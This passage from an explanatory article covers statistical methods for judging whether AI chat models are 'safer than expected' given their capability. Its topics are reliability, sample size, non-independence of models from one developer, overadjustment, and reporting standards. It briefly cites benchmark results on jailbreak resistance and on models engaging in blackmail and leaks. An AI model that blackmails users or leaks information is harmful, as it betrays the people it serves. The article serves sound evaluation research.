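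Putting these figures into the formula, with 0.96 for capability, gives residual reliabilities of about 0.97 for jailbreak resistance and 0.62 for avoiding blackmail and leaks. The choice of questions therefore adds little error for most of these tests. The estimates don't cover differences between runs, because each test was run only once per model.

### What hundreds of models make possible

The audit's main weakness is its small number of models. In the same appendix, Wang and colleagues calculated that with 18 models they had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. Their failure to find a correlation between the safety tests and task success is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Random groups of seven from the 18 models also gave correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative, a quarter of the time, so the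 early trade-off was not good evidence of a real one.

The table below shows how this uncertainty shrinks as the number of models grows. The middle column gives the range in which 95% of sample correlations would fall if the true correlation were zero. The last column gives the standard error of the line's prediction for a model two standard deviations above average in capability, assuming a correlation of 0.81 and safety scores with a standard deviation of 10 points.

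| Independent models | Correlations that chance alone produces | Standard error of the expected safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.75 to +0.75 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | −0.44 to +0.44 | 2.9 points |
| 200 | −0.14 to +0.14 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000 | −0.06 to +0.06 | 0.4 points |

Miller and colleagues had 1,060 models for one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons. With that many, researchers can check whether the trend is curved, fit separate lines to different groups, and still have models left to test the predictions. Small image classifiers also take little enough computing power to train that researchers can train the same network several times and see how much its residual varies by chance. Researchers who study chat models mostly have to use whichever models companies have released, and twenty models are too few to tell a gentle curve from a straight line with an outlier.

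Adding more models doesn't correct the flattening, but image researchers largely avoid it because they measure accuracy on the horizontal axis precisely. With 10,000 test photographs, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about half a point. If accuracies vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of the measured accuracies is above 0.99.

### Why models from one developer are not independent

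The figures in the table are also based on the assumption that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, and sometimes one is a modified copy of another. If a developer's safety training is unusually strict, all of its models may lie above the line for the same reason.

Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect. For N models in groups of m, whose residuals have a correlation of ρ within each group,

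effective number of models = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Twenty models from five developers, four from each, with ρ = 0.5, are therefore worth only eight independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied the same idea to five language models that voted on whether software packages involved cryptography, and found that their votes were worth about 1.6 independent ones. (The formula applies to averages, such as the overall height of a trend line. The slope usually suffers less if each developer's models cover a wide range of capability.)

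The developer's share of the remaining variation in Wang and colleagues' data can serve as a rough value of ρ, which is 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. At these values, their 33 models from seven developers provide about as much information as 15 independent models on blackmail and leaks, and about as much as 11 on jailbreaks.

To allow for this, Wang and colleagues resampled developers instead of models. They drew eight developers from the eight in the comparison, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance using all the models from each developer drawn. They did this for every possible draw. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.17 to 0.97, while treating the 19 models as independent would give roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The lower end matters most, because moving it from roughly 0.4 to 0.17 means the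 link may be weak rather than fairly strong. With some choices of scores for the two missing models, the lower end fell to −0.22. The interval is also only approximate, because eight developers are few to resample.

The direction of a trend can differ between developers too. More capable models tended to do better at avoiding blackmail and leaks among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59), but worse among Qwen's and Mistral's (−0.90 and −1.00). Each correlation comes from only four to eight models, and with four models a perfect correlation in either direction happens by chance one time in twelve. Still, a single line fitted to all the models may not describe any one developer's models well.

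Grouping models by developer misses some connections between them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 open models with the same architecture, many from different organisations. They fell into six families, each descended from a separately trained base model. The paper's tests also confirmed that Mistral's Miqu-70B was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, though grouping by developer would count the two as unrelated.

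Even models with no known connection make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed more regardless of developer. These errors are on knowledge questions, so we can't use them to estimate ρ for safety residuals, but they are a reason to suspect that resampling by developer still leaves the intervals too narrow.

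### When greater capability causes the safety gain

Adjusting for capability can also remove a real improvement. Suppose a training method teaches a model more facts, which raises its truthfulness score by 8 points. If the trend line predicts an 8-point gain from the model's higher capability, the adjusted score doesn't change, although users now get more true answers. Epidemiologists call this overadjustment. Capability is a mediator here, a step between a cause and its effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that adjusting for a mediator gives exactly zero if the whole effect runs through it, and can exaggerate or reverse the effect if other routes work in the opposite direction. In their simulation, the risk of breast cancer was 2 percentage points higher in women with more education than in other women, but adjusting for smoking, which education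 reduces, raised the difference to 13 points. Similarly, a method that adds 8 points of safety through capability and loses 3 in other ways makes the model 5 points safer, but the model's adjusted score falls by 3.

### What to report with a residual

A reader can't judge a residual without knowing how the researchers calculated it. The table lists what to publish with a residual and gives an invented example.

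| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference set | 26 chat models from six developers, all named, with release dates; the model being scored is not among them |
| Axis scaling | Capability in standard deviations from the reference average; safety in percentage points |
| Fit | Expected safety = 60 + 8.1 × capability; correlation 0.81; reliability of both tests 0.95 |
| Raw scores | Capability +1.0; safety 75.1 |
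| Residual and 95% interval | +7.0 points (−0.6 to +14.6) |
| Sensitivity checks | +4 to +9 when leaving out one developer at a time; +5 with a different capability score; +6 with a curve instead of a line |

The interval around a residual should cover both noise in the tests and uncertainty about the line. In the example, safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so noise in the two tests gives the residual a standard error of 2.9 points. If residuals have a correlation of 0.5 within developers, the 26 models provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and uncertainty about the line adds a standard error of 2.6 points. The combined standard error is 3.9 points, so the interval extends about 8 points on each side. A model that scores 7 points above expectations may therefore be no safer than expected. With real data, one can estimate the interval by resampling developers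 and test questions together and refitting the line each time.

The sensitivity checks should include refitting the line to recent models only, because the relations between benchmarks change. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variance in four capability benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. With so few models, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

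Researchers comparing training methods may also benefit from putting the training method and the capability score into one regression. Elman and colleagues advise against calculating residuals and then analysing them, because any pattern in the residuals may come from the raw score they still resemble. *Resilience in Alzheimer's disease* compared ordinary residuals with ones corrected for their link to the raw score, and some of the associations with patients' characteristics changed direction. A developer shouldn't advertise a model as safer than expected if its residual changes sign under a reasonable alternative analysis.
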